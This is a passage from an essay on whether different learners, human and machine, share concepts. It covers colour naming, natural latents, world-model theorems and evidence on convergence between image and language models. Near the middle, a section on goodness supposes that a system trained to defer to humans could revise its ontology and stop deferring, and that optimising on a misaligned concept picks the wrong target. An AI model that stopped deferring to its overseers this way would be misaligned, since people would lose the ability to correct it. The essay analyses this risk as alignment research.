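The model also predicts that people will use a new word inconsistently near the value of *β* at which its category splits off as *β* rises. The model places two languages, Agarabi and Dyimini, soon after blue has split off. Dyimini has a clear category for blue, while Agarabi speakers agree less about theirs.

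The model's clearest failure is that it predicts yellow will appear before black, white and red, whereas the languages with the simplest vocabularies have no dominant yellow category. The model also relies on an estimate of how often people need to talk about each colour, which the researchers drew from the naming data. When they assumed instead that every colour was equally common, the languages were still close to the optimum, 0.24 bits away, but the predicted categories matched the real ones much less well, with the mismatch rising from 0.18 to 0.39 on a scale where 0 means identical.

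These results suggest that only a narrow range of colour vocabularies works well for creatures with the same eyes and roughly the same needs. Zaslavsky and colleagues attribute much of the variation within that range to small changes in a single number. The results can't show that the world alone fixes colour categories, because the optimum depends on human colour vision and would be different for a bee.

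*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) later applied the same formula to names for animals and household objects, and recovered parts of the order in which languages seem to acquire general words for animals. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) considers words for relatives, and points out that it is unclear how to measure a blurred idea of an aunt, even though it makes sense to say that people have a blurred idea of a shade of blue.

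*Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023) uses neural networks as simulated speakers to examine how languages could become efficient without anyone planning it. Networks that both learned from earlier learners and used the words to communicate developed efficient color vocabularies similar to human ones. Neither learning nor communication alone produced this result as clearly.

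### Words that translate, more or less

Colour is unusual because we have a good model of how people see it. For most words, researchers have to infer similarity from how people use language. In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared the similarity structure of 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. For each meaning, they used large collections of text to find which words were close to it in each language, then checked whether these neighbours matched across languages.

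Words for numbers, quantities and relatives matched best across languages. Words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts matched much less well. Languages matched better if they were historically related, or if their speakers lived near one another or had similar cultures.

Words for natural kinds did surprisingly badly, given that the world should do most to fix these categories. But texts record what people write about a thing as well as what they take it to be. If dogs appear mostly in articles about pets in one language and about herding in another, the neighbours of "dog" will differ even if speakers of both languages pick out the same animals. In Shea's terms, the speakers may share a concept even though their conceptions differ. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, a 2026 paper that links differences in word meaning to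 climate, gives the example of "rose", which suggests romance in some languages but not in others.

Researchers can also study which ideas share a word. Russian uses "ruka" for both the arm and the hand, and English uses "funny" for both the humorous and the odd. *From Text to Thought* explains that two ideas often share a word when speakers think of them as similar, so researchers can estimate how similar two ideas are by counting how often they share a word. Emotion words vary a good deal between languages. According to *Beyond English*, English "anger" is mainly related to rage, but the corresponding words are closer to envy in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus and to pride in the Austronesian languages.

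### How far speakers of one language agree

People who share a language differ too. In 1973 the linguist William Labov asked people to name containers of various heights and widths, and found that they drew the line between cups and bowls in different places. They disagreed most about the atypical ones.

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count how many versions of a concept there are. They gave each of 1,799 people in the United States one of ten animals or one of ten politicians. Someone assigned "finch" answered 36 questions, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Every question appeared twice, and people gave the same answer 88% of the time, so the answers weren't random.

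Marti and colleagues then used a statistical procedure to sort people into groups with similar answers. The procedure adds a group only when doing so explains the answers much better, and it allows for inconsistency in each person's replies. With up to about a hundred people per word, they found between 5 and 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. They also used ecologists' method for estimating how many species they have missed, which put the number of versions in the wider population as high as about 50 for some words.

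The chance that two people share a version depends less on how many versions there are than on how common each one is. If 80% of people have the same version, two people chosen at random will share it at least 64% of the time, however many rare versions there are. In this experiment, the chance that two people shared a version ranged from 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians. People tended to think about two-thirds of others would agree with their answer, even when hardly anyone did.

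In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, and the procedure found similar numbers of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and don't have feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

The exact counts deserve some caution because the procedure assumes that people come in distinct types, and it would divide them into groups even if their weightings of features varied smoothly. People who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin would also probably still point to the same birds if asked to find a finch, so they would pass the sorting test despite failing the test of similarity structure. Still, the experiment shows that even common nouns have no single human similarity structure.

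Shared words may reduce the differences. *Mind Melds*, a 2024 study, reports that verbal labels make people's representations more alike. It also notes that biology limits how much they can differ, since nobody's meaning of "blue" extends into the ultraviolet.

### What to compare a machine with

If people differ this much, "human-like" describes a range, and a machine should be compared with the spread among people. Suppose a program gives the same answers as the average person to 70% of questions about similarity. The program is within the human range if two people also usually agree on 70%, but well outside it if they usually agree on 95%. Each concept needs its own comparison, because people agree about some concepts far more than others.

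An average can also mislead. Marti and colleagues cite the psychologists Ledyard Tucker and Samuel Messick, who warned in 1963 that the "average person" in a study may not resemble anyone who took part. If half of a group thinks of penguins mainly as birds and the other half mainly as sea creatures, a program that matches the average may be unlike every member of the group.

*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the colour names used by vision-language models, programs that take in both pictures and text, matched people's well for typical examples of colours but much less well for other shades. The models also used 21 common colour terms, compared with the 11 basic ones found in studies of people. Some of these differences may be like those between human speakers, because people also disagree most about untypical cases, and the number of colour terms varies between languages.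 To find out, researchers would have to check whether the models differ from people more than people differ from one another.

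## When one learner's concepts can be translated into another's

The natural abstraction hypothesis goes much further than Boyd's account of natural kinds. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes abstraction as summarising the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it. A full description of the atoms in a car wheel would take more than 10²⁶ numbers, according to AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers. The wheel's effect on the rest of the car depends on only a handful of numbers, such as its size and how fast it is turning.

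The hypothesis is that most things affect distant things only through a few summary quantities like these, and that a wide range of minds will come to use the same summaries, including most of the concepts people use. Either claim could be true without the other. The Sun's pull on a planet depends on little more than the Sun's mass and its distance, but bees survive without the concept of mass. And learners might agree about something because they have similar eyes or have read the same books, even if nothing about the world made their way of describing it better than others.

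### Two agents and a pair of cards

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from Quine's point that theories with the same predictions can describe the world in very different terms. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a model of the same two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, which might be two places or one place at two times. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of observations, but they may explain the observations with different latent variables, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable can be calculated from Bob's, whichever one he uses.

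Two conditions decide whether she can have it. The first is mediation, which means that the latent variable accounts for the whole connection between the observables. Once we know its value, learning *X*₁ tells us nothing more about *X*₂:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy, which means that each observable is enough by itself to reveal the latent variable:

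Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

Suppose a machine prints cards in pairs, with a letter and a digit on each card. It picks one letter at random for both cards, then picks each card's digit separately.

| Possible latent variable | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The letter | yes | yes |
| The letter and the first card's digit | yes | no, the second card doesn't show that digit |
| Whether the letter is a vowel | no, an A on one card still means an A on the other | yes |
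| The first card's digit | no | no |

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if it meets both conditions, as only the letter does here. They prove that if Alice's and Bob's latent variables both satisfy mediation, Alice has her guarantee exactly when hers is natural.

A natural latent is enough because Bob's latent variable determines Alice's. Bob's satisfies mediation, so once its value is fixed, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, and *f*₁(*X*₁) doesn't help predict *f*₂(*X*₂). But both equal Alice's latent variable, and a quantity can be useless for predicting itself only if it has just one possible value. So Alice's latent variable can have only one value for each value of Bob's. In the card example, if Bob's explanation left open whether the letter was an A or a B, seeing the first card would still tell him something about the second, so his explanation would be incomplete.

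The proof in the other direction relies on Bob being free to choose *X*₁ itself as his latent variable. It is a poor explanation, but it satisfies mediation, because someone who already knows *X*₁ can't learn more about it from *X*₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so her latent variable must be computable from *X*₁ alone. Bob could also have chosen *X*₂, so hers must be computable from *X*₂ alone too. Together these requirements are the redundancy condition.

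Alice's latent variable has to satisfy mediation from the start, because otherwise the result would be trivial. For example, Bob can always work out that these are cards, because that never varies, but it doesn't explain why the letters match.

The translation may work in only one direction. If Alice's latent variable is the letter and Bob's is the letter plus the first card's digit, Bob can work out Alice's variable, but she can't work out his digit. If both latent variables are natural, each agent can calculate the other's.

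Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the theorem to judge which of their concepts will survive a change of theory. Temperature survived when physicists went from treating heat as a fluid to treating it as the motion of molecules. Where the two theories make the same predictions, the theorem would explain why the new one had to contain something from which physicists could recover temperature.

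Wentworth and Lorell also give some reason to think that learners will form natural latents. Any latent variable that explains the whole connection between the inputs contains at least as much information as the natural one, so a learner with little storage has a reason to keep the natural one. A learner that can't rely on any single input has a reason to track information that it can also get from the others. They offer these arguments as intuitions and don't prove them.

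### Temperature and a biased coin

The main physical example is a gas in a sealed container. Suppose we know how much gas there is but not how hot it is. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 25 million billion molecules, and their average energy gives the temperature to better than one part in a hundred million, so we can work out the temperature of the whole gas from any cubic millimetre. Collisions also scramble the molecules so thoroughly that, once we know the temperature, we can learn practically nothing more about one cubic millimetre from the details of another some way off. Temperature is therefore very nearly a natural latent. If aliens had a theory that explained why separate samples of the gas resemble each other, we could work out the temperature from the quantities in their theory, even if they had no word for it.

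The two observables can also be the same thing at different times. A mug has the same chip in its rim in the morning and at night, but the movement of the coffee at breakfast doesn't help us predict its movement after dinner. The lasting features are roughly a natural latent between morning and night. This may be why many learners would find a concept of a persisting object useful.

The conditions usually hold only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If Bob's latent variable falls short of mediation by ε₁ bits, and each observable leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent variable, then Bob's latent variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent variable.

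In their example, Carol has a coin with an unknown bias. The bias is the long-run share of heads, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails was in the majority, then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches of flips are the observables. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. The majority in the first batch is approximately redundant, because the second batch will usually have the same majority.

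If the second batch has 600 heads, the chance that tails had the majority in the first is only a few in a million. If it has 510, the chance is about one in three. Averaged over every possible second batch, the uncertainty is 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell check this with a rough calculation. 1,000 flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the uncertainty is significant only when the bias is between 0.47 and 0.53. That happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then at most one bit.

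By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the majority in the first batch. The first batch determines its own majority exactly, which halves the bound. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits. The majority, however, is a poor guide to the bias, since a coin that gives 55% heads and one that gives 95% will nearly always produce the same majority.

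### What the agents must already share

The theorem allows for small errors in mediation and redundancy but not, in general, for small disagreements between the agents' predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample in which a million random bits go into a cable and a million bits come out. Alice is almost certain that the output is a copy of the input, while Bob is almost certain that the cable is broken and the output is random. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

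Alice needs the whole message to explain why the input and output match, so her natural latent contains a million bits. Bob thinks there is nothing to explain, so his contains none. Each latent meets the two conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. The agents' predictions are only about 50 bits apart by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because it would take about 50 bits of evidence to persuade either of them. If Bob checked 50 bits of the output and they all matched the input, he would think there was an even chance that the cable worked.

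It seems odd to call their predictions similar when Alice expects a perfect copy and Bob expects noise. The essay concedes that a different measure of similarity might avoid the problem. It also describes a way to construct the latents so that predictions of the message based on Alice's latent and on Bob's differ by only about 100 bits on average. For other cases, it proves a weaker bound, which gets worse as the number of observables grows. One commenter doubted that the sensitivity was a flaw, since a short report of a decisive experiment can change how researchers think about a whole subject. That seems right, but it means we can't infer that two learners share concepts just because a little evidence would make them agree.

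Alice and Bob also have to divide their observations in the same way. Suppose Bob treats the two letters on the printed cards as one observable and the two digits as the other. He can't learn anything about the digits from the letters, so his natural latent is empty. The shared letter is a natural latent only for someone who treats each card as one observable. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture observables that are separate in space or time, and most creatures of our size would easily divide the world that way. But someone who thinks aliens might not divide the world into objects will want an argument for that division too.

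Even agents who agree about everything may have no natural latent to find. An exact one exists only when something about *X*₁ always matches something about *X*₂, and that match accounts for the whole connection between them. A little noise can prevent this. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) describes Alice and Bob watching the same room through cameras in opposite corners. Suppose each camera reports only whether a lamp is on or off, both answers are equally common, and the cameras disagree 1% of the time. Since every combination of reports sometimes occurs, Alice and Bob have no informative fact that each can determine with certainty from their own report.

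*Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, also from 2026, connects natural latents with two older measures in information theory. The first is the most information that both agents can read off exactly, which is zero in the lamp example. The second is the least information that a latent variable needs to explain the connection between the reports completely, which is 0.99 bits. Mutual information, the usual measure of how much knowing one report reduces uncertainty about the other, is 0.92 bits. An exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal.

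Alice's report is still a good approximate latent for the lamp. It fully accounts for the connection between her report and Bob's, and Bob's report leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. If the cameras disagreed 10% of the time, that uncertainty would rise to 0.47 bits. So when real learners have imperfect senses, how well their concepts translate depends on how closely their observations agree.

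Even when a good translation exists, it may be hard to find. Wentworth and Lorell point out that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words stand for which latent variables. The theorem shows that a rule for calculating Alice's latent exists, but the rule could be enormously complicated.

### Learners with different senses

The person and the heat camera in the kitchen don't meet the theorem's assumptions, because they don't observe the same things. We can still ask what they have in common by treating what the person sees as *X*₁ and what the camera records as *X*₂. A natural latent would be something that can be inferred from either one alone and that explains why the two are correlated. The heat of the coffee comes close. The pattern on the glaze doesn't qualify because the camera can't detect it. Likewise, the ultraviolet markings on a flower don't qualify for a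 person and a bee, because the person can't see them.

This shows which concepts the person and the program could share, but not that they will share them. Alice and Bob each have a model of both observables, while the person has only seen the mug and the program has only received heat pictures. The program may do well enough with patches of warmth and never form the concept of coffee. With a heat camera, the person could observe both *X*₁ and *X*₂, and would then have a reason to look for what connects them.

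### What capable agents have to learn

Other theorems give reason to think that capable agents in the same surroundings will at least make similar predictions. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, researchers at Google DeepMind, proved that an agent that can cope with a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a similar result for agents that can achieve many different goals in an unchanging environment.

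Their environment has a fixed list of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with some probability *P*. The agent receives goals that consist of up to *n* steps in order, or a choice between several such sequences. It needn't be perfect, but its chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then work out each probability with an error of at most

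√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The observer does this by offering the agent a choice of goals. Suppose that pulling a lever sometimes turns on a green light. The observer asks a robot to choose between getting the light at most 30 times in 100 pulls and getting it more than 30 times, and to show its choice by its first action. A competent robot will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. The observer can then repeat the offer with other numbers to find where the robot switches goals, which will be close to the light's real frequency.

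If the light comes on half the time and the robot does at least 80% as well as the best possible agent, the error is at most 25 percentage points for goals of 11 steps, 8 points for 101 steps and 2.5 points for 1,001 steps. If the light comes on in only 1% of pulls, the error with 101 steps can be as large as 1.6 points. That is more than the probability itself, so the robot may not have learned that the light can come on at all. Agents that pursue only immediate results needn't have such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even the best possible agent of this type give no information about the probabilities.

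They also tried the method on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't apply to them. Even so, the average error in the recovered model fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This result is more informative than the good regulator theorem of 1970, according to which anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. As Richens and colleagues point out, an agent qualifies as a model under that theorem even if it takes the same action in every state.

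But the new theorems don't show which concepts an agent uses. Their set-up specifies the states and actions, and an observer who asks about the green light already has the concept of a green light. Richens and colleagues aim to recover the environment's real probabilities, not how the agent represents them.

Two representations can translate perfectly into each other and still give very different similarity structures. In one number game, two players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. If we write the numbers in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, the game is the same as noughts and crosses. A program that played noughts and crosses perfectly might represent the board as lines or as sums, and we couldn't tell which from its moves. The corners are similar as positions on the board, while 2 and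 3 are similar as numbers.

An agent can also predict well without knowing what causes what. When someone switches on a kettle, its light comes on and its element heats up. A robot that only flips the switch can predict both without knowing whether the light causes the heat. But it would need to know that to predict whether the kettle will still heat up after somebody removes the bulb. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

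Their proof covers only agents that can observe everything relevant about their surroundings, and they say it is unclear what an agent with incomplete information would have to learn about latent variables. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment and may act at random, and also proves it for less general agents. This brings the theorem closer to describing real learners, but it still concerns how well an agent knows a given environment, so two agents could satisfy it while dividing the same environment into different concepts.

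### Shared world or shared pressures

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a 2024 essay, argues that when learners agree, it is almost entirely because they are alike. In its example, two learners are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera, and only the first will form the concept "blue". The essay makes similar points about learners that live in different surroundings or have different amounts of memory.

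Its clearest example concerns how goals affect concepts. In a simple game, a program moves a cursor around a grid of 36 black or white squares and can change the colour of the square under the cursor. It scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. With plenty of memory, the program can learn the right action for each square separately. If its training penalises long programs, it will probably group the squares into "top half" and "bottom half". A second program with the same grid and the same penalty, but which scores points for white squares around the edge and black ones in the middle, needs the categories "edge" and "middle" instead.

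The essay concludes that the hypothesis avoids counterexamples only if it is restricted to learners with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, which would make it nearly trivial.

In the comments below the essay, a defender of the hypothesis agreed about surroundings but not about the other conditions. People can't see infrared light or microwaves, but they found the concepts useful as they became more capable. On this account, any environment has a definite set of natural abstractions. Weak or specialised learners use different parts of the set, while a learner with general-purpose abilities eventually needs nearly all of it. Such a learner could calculate everything from atoms upwards, but that would take an enormous amount of computation. The defender said it would count against the hypothesis if two highly capable general learners with different goals or limits settled on different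 concepts.

That keeps the hypothesis from being trivial but makes it hard to test. The grid programs and the heat camera no longer count as evidence against it, because their abilities are too narrow. The most capable AI systems don't provide a clean test either, since they have learned so much from human writing and pictures. *An Ontology of Representations* makes this objection, arguing that AI systems are converging on the human-scale world as our instruments and theories present it. The choice of scale matters because the bacterium-sized physicist could manage without the concept of inertia.

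Another commenter imagined both grid programs playing on the same board. Each would have to predict the other's moves, so each would need the other's categories. Machines that work with people may learn many human concepts for the same reason. But "edge" and "middle" would be worth learning on that board only because one program's moves depended on them.

A milder view, the convergent abstraction hypothesis, appeared in May 2026. Its supporters accept that different learners often arrive at the same concepts, but suggest this may be because they all have to compress their data, work at similar scales and learn from similar examples. They compare this to sharks and dolphins, which came to have similar shapes because both have to move quickly through water and both started with a backbone. Squid also hunt in water but have no backbone, and they look quite different. Similarly, the agreement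 between learners may break down if one of the pressures they share changes.

Both hypotheses predict that similar learners will agree, so the similarities that researchers have measured between neural networks don't favor either one. A better test would keep the world the same and change the learners' senses, goals, memory or training one at a time. A concept that remained after every change would probably depend more on the world than on the learners. The halves of the grid wouldn't remain, but temperature might well, since any learner that explains how separate parts of a gas are related must be able to calculate it.

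The philosophical essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, by Del Rivo, gives three reasons why an advanced AI might form concepts very unlike ours. There may be many workable ways to divide up reality. Some concepts that people lack may be more useful than the ones they have. And reality may be very different from how we describe it, in which case a system that understood it better would move further from our concepts.

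Del Rivo expects some kinds of concepts to diverge from ours more than others as machines become more capable. Once a system can reliably pick out dogs or tables, there may be no better way to do it than by the features people use, so greater ability needn't make its concepts any stranger. Theories are more likely to change. We have replaced the ancient Greeks' physics but kept much the same concept of a dog. A machine might also invent concepts for particular activities, as people invented "pawn" for chess, and nobody would need these concepts unless they took up the activity.

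This is more plausible than a single forecast for all concepts. It is also partly compatible with the natural abstraction hypothesis, whose defenders can say that new physical concepts were natural all along and people haven't found them yet. But people might struggle to understand them. Del Rivo compares this to a modern physicist trying to explain electronics in the year 500.

### Whether goodness is a natural concept

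The disagreement matters most to AI researchers when they want a machine to act on the concept. If goodness or kindness is a natural abstraction, a capable system will probably form the concept anyway, and researchers might only need to find it and direct the system towards it through training. AISafety.info suggests this could make it much easier to give AI systems safe goals. It says that any particular moral outlook, such as the virtue ethics of ancient Athens, is unlikely to be natural in this sense, but that some parts of human values, or some things they depend on, might be.

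The gas example doesn't carry over easily to moral concepts. Any sample of the gas reveals its temperature, but two observers can agree about everything that happened at a meeting and still disagree about whether someone behaved well. We could count people's moral judgements among the observables, but a latent variable that explained them would be a concept of what people call good, which is different from goodness if people are sometimes wrong.

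If the convergent abstraction hypothesis is correct, a machine's concept of goodness could match ours in every case anyone has checked and still differ elsewhere. The photograph program gave the same answers as the heat program for all four mugs, but someone who used it to find the hottest drink in the house would choose the blackest mug, even if it held iced water. A machine that searches for the best possible action may go wrong in the same way, because the search selects whatever scores highest by the machine's concept, even where that concept differs from ours. Similarly, researchers have found small changes to pictures that cause image-recognition networks to misclassify them.

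Del Rivo worries that a system could revise its ontology after its designers have given it a goal. Suppose they train it to defer to human beings, and it then adopts a theory in which "human being" is no longer a real kind of thing. If the old category were a natural latent and the new theory met the theorem's conditions, the system could still calculate which things had belonged to that category. But the theorem doesn't show that the system would keep deferring to them.

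## Whether image models and language models come to represent things alike

A language model trained only on text and an image model trained only on photographs have no kind of input in common. They are about the best example AI offers of learners with different senses. If such networks still arrive at the same similarity structure, that is some evidence that the world itself makes some ways of representing it more likely than others.

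### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that image models and language models are already coming to represent things alike. It claims that as networks grow larger and learn from more data, their representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the networks are gradually learning to model the things that cast them.

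The main experiment in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The researchers gave each picture to an image model and its caption to a language model, and recorded the numbers each layer produced. For each item, they found the ten pictures with the closest numbers in the image model and the ten captions with the closest numbers in the language model, then counted how many items appeared in both sets. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its sets overlapped with those of the image models. In a separate test of 78 image models, the ones that did well on more tasks also represented pictures more similarly to one another.

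The overlap between image models and language models reached only about 0.16, meaning that on average they shared fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why image models and language models might come to represent things alike. First, each extra task rules out some ways of representing the data. A program that only predicts whether someone will blow on a drink might need only the darkness of the mug's glaze, but if it also has to predict when the drink will be cold and whether the mug will leave a warm ring, it needs something much closer to temperature. Second, if there is a best representation, a large network is more likely to find it, while two small ones may end up with different approximations. Third, training favours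 simple solutions, and there are fewer simple solutions than complicated ones.

The pressure from extra tasks comes partly from the world, since the tasks have to be about something in it. The preference for simplicity comes from the networks and how people train them. That preference therefore fits the convergent abstraction hypothesis, which attributes agreement to shared pressures on learners, at least as well as it fits the natural abstraction hypothesis.

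Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence is guaranteed. The world is a series of events, and a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together or came from random moments. Apart from a constant, the best such network gives observations *a* and *b* the similarity

*K*(*a*, *b*) = log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*)) ]

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the two occur close together. Suppose that mugs and steam each turn up in 10% of moments, and both turn up in 4%. If they were unrelated, they would coincide in only 1%. The ratio is 4, so the similarity is 2 if we use logarithms to base 2. If a camera shows a mug exactly when a text mentions one, and the same is true of steam, then the network that learns from pictures and the network that learns from text will both arrive at 2.

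The proof by Huh and colleagues requires every medium to distinguish all the same events, so it covers only learners whose data differ in form but not in information. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and a belief in free speech, to use their example, is hard to photograph. They suggest that the information two media share limits how closely the models' representations can match. In a small test, more detailed captions produced a closer match. They also don't expect systems built for one narrow task to converge, and they acknowledge that AI researchers may be steering their systems towards human-like representations.

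### Three ways to score a match

The measure in the main experiment is called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. If *A*(*i*) is the set of the *k* items closest to item *i* in one model, and *B*(*i*) is the corresponding set in the other, then

overlap = average over all items *i* of |*A*(*i*) ∩ *B*(*i*)| / *k*

where |*A*(*i*) ∩ *B*(*i*)| is the number of items in both sets. Here is an invented example with six items and two neighbours each.

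| Item | Two closest pictures | Two closest captions | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | tiger, dog | dog, tiger | 1 |
| Tiger | cat, dog | cat, dog | 1 |
| Dog | cat, tiger | cat, tennis ball | 1/2 |
| Orange | lemon, tennis ball | lemon, tiger | 1/2 |
| Lemon | tennis ball, orange | orange, dog | 1/2 |
| Tennis ball | lemon, orange | dog, cat | 0 |

The shares add up to 3.5, so the overlap is 3.5/6, or 0.58. That should be compared with 0.4, not zero, because two unrelated models would share *k*/(*n* − 1) of their neighbours on average, where *n* is the number of items, which here is 2/5. In a collection this small, an item's neighbours may also not be much like it. The dog is one of the lemon's neighbours in the language model only because every item must have two and no remaining item is closer.

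With ten neighbours among 1,024 items, unrelated models would score 10/1,023 by chance, or about 0.0098. The score of 0.16 is about sixteen times that, but far below 1.

Neighbour overlap ignores how far apart most items are, whereas representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses the distances between all pairs of items. A researcher lists these distances for each model and measures how similarly the two lists rank the pairs from closest to farthest. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative score means that pairs close together in one model tend to be far apart in the other.

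Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares all pairs of items, but it uses the sizes of the similarities, not just their order. This makes it depend mostly on the few directions in which the items differ most. It runs from 0 to 1.

The measures can give quite different results for the same data. For the four original mugs, which one program represented by temperature and the other by darkness, the overlap of single nearest neighbours is 0, RSA is −0.52 and CKA is 0.16.

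Huh and colleagues chose neighbour overlap partly because CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even between models that work with the same kind of data. They argue that the exact similarity a model assigns to unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Their argument is reasonable, but much of the evidence for convergence therefore depends on what counts as a near neighbour.

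### Why larger networks can look more alike

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can score higher on similarity measures without being more alike. One reason is their width, the number of values in each layer. In a space with many dimensions, random arrows are nearly at right angles. Two wide networks with nothing in common may therefore both represent almost every pair of items as equally dissimilar, which CKA counts as agreement. For 1,024 items, two independent sets of random numbers score about 0.11 on CKA if each item has 128 numbers, and about 0.80 if each has 4,096. The neighbour overlap expected by chance doesn't depend on width.

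Comparing deeper networks also inflates the scores. Nobody knows in advance which layer of an image model corresponds to which layer of a language model, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match. A 12-layer model and a 32-layer model have 384 pairs to compare, while a 40-layer model and an 80-layer model have 3,200. The best of 3,200 random scores will usually be higher than the best of 384.

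Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture goes with a random one, and then repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. Any match that remains is due to chance. After many shuffles they find a threshold *τ* that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. They then replace the real score *s* with

(*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)

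or with zero if *s* is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, and a perfect score stays at 1.

They applied this to the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs and 204 combinations of an image model and a language model. Before the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86. Afterwards it was 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation between neighbour overlap and the language model's ability stayed near 0.85. The models agreed on which items were near each other, but not on the distances, even among close neighbours. Comparisons between video models and language models gave similar results, although neighbour overlap rose clearly only for the larger video models.

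Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student. It claims only that networks are converging on which things they represent as near each other, not that they are converging on the overall arrangement. The Platonic hypothesis implies this one, but the reverse doesn't follow.

Networks can get a high CKA score without having learned anything. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models with each other and found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models but 0.864 between models with random weights. The untrained networks had the same inputs and similar designs, which was enough to produce the high score.

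### Neighbours in a larger crowd

Two models may share an item's nearest neighbours in a small collection but not in a large one, where the nearest neighbours are more similar to the item. Suppose 1% of pictures show vehicles. A collection of 1,024 pictures then contains about ten vehicles, so the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may simply be the other vehicles, and two models can match perfectly if both have something like the category "vehicle". A million pictures would include about ten thousand vehicles, and the models would match only if the same ten were closest to the car in both. An image model's nearest neighbours might be different cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model's might be captions about the same make of car, whatever the angle.

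Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the collection. They compared DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, with the language model OpenLLaMA. When the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is less than one shared neighbour for every ten items. For the single nearest neighbour, the overlap fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

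These scores are still far above chance, which is less than one in a million for ten neighbours among 15 million. But models with the same representation would match however large the collection, so beating chance isn't enough to show convergence.

The overlap might have fallen because close neighbours are always hard to match in a large collection. To check, Koepke and colleagues compared pairs of models that work with the same medium. As the collection grew to a million, two sizes of OpenLLaMA shared their nearest neighbour 59% to 62% of the time, and two sizes of DINOv2 did so 35% to 45% of the time. The models in each pair share a design and training method, so they would be expected to match well. DINOv2 and CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with captions, make a fairer comparison, and their overlap was lower. Still, the overlap fell by no more than half in any of the same-medium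 pairs, while the overlap between picture and caption neighbours fell about fiftyfold.

The match between pictures and text held steady when Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection. They counted the nearest 1%, or about ten items out of 1,024 and ten thousand out of a million. So the image model and the language model still largely agreed about broad groups as the collection grew, but not about the finer distinctions within them. Tests with text and video, and with text and sound, showed the same pattern.

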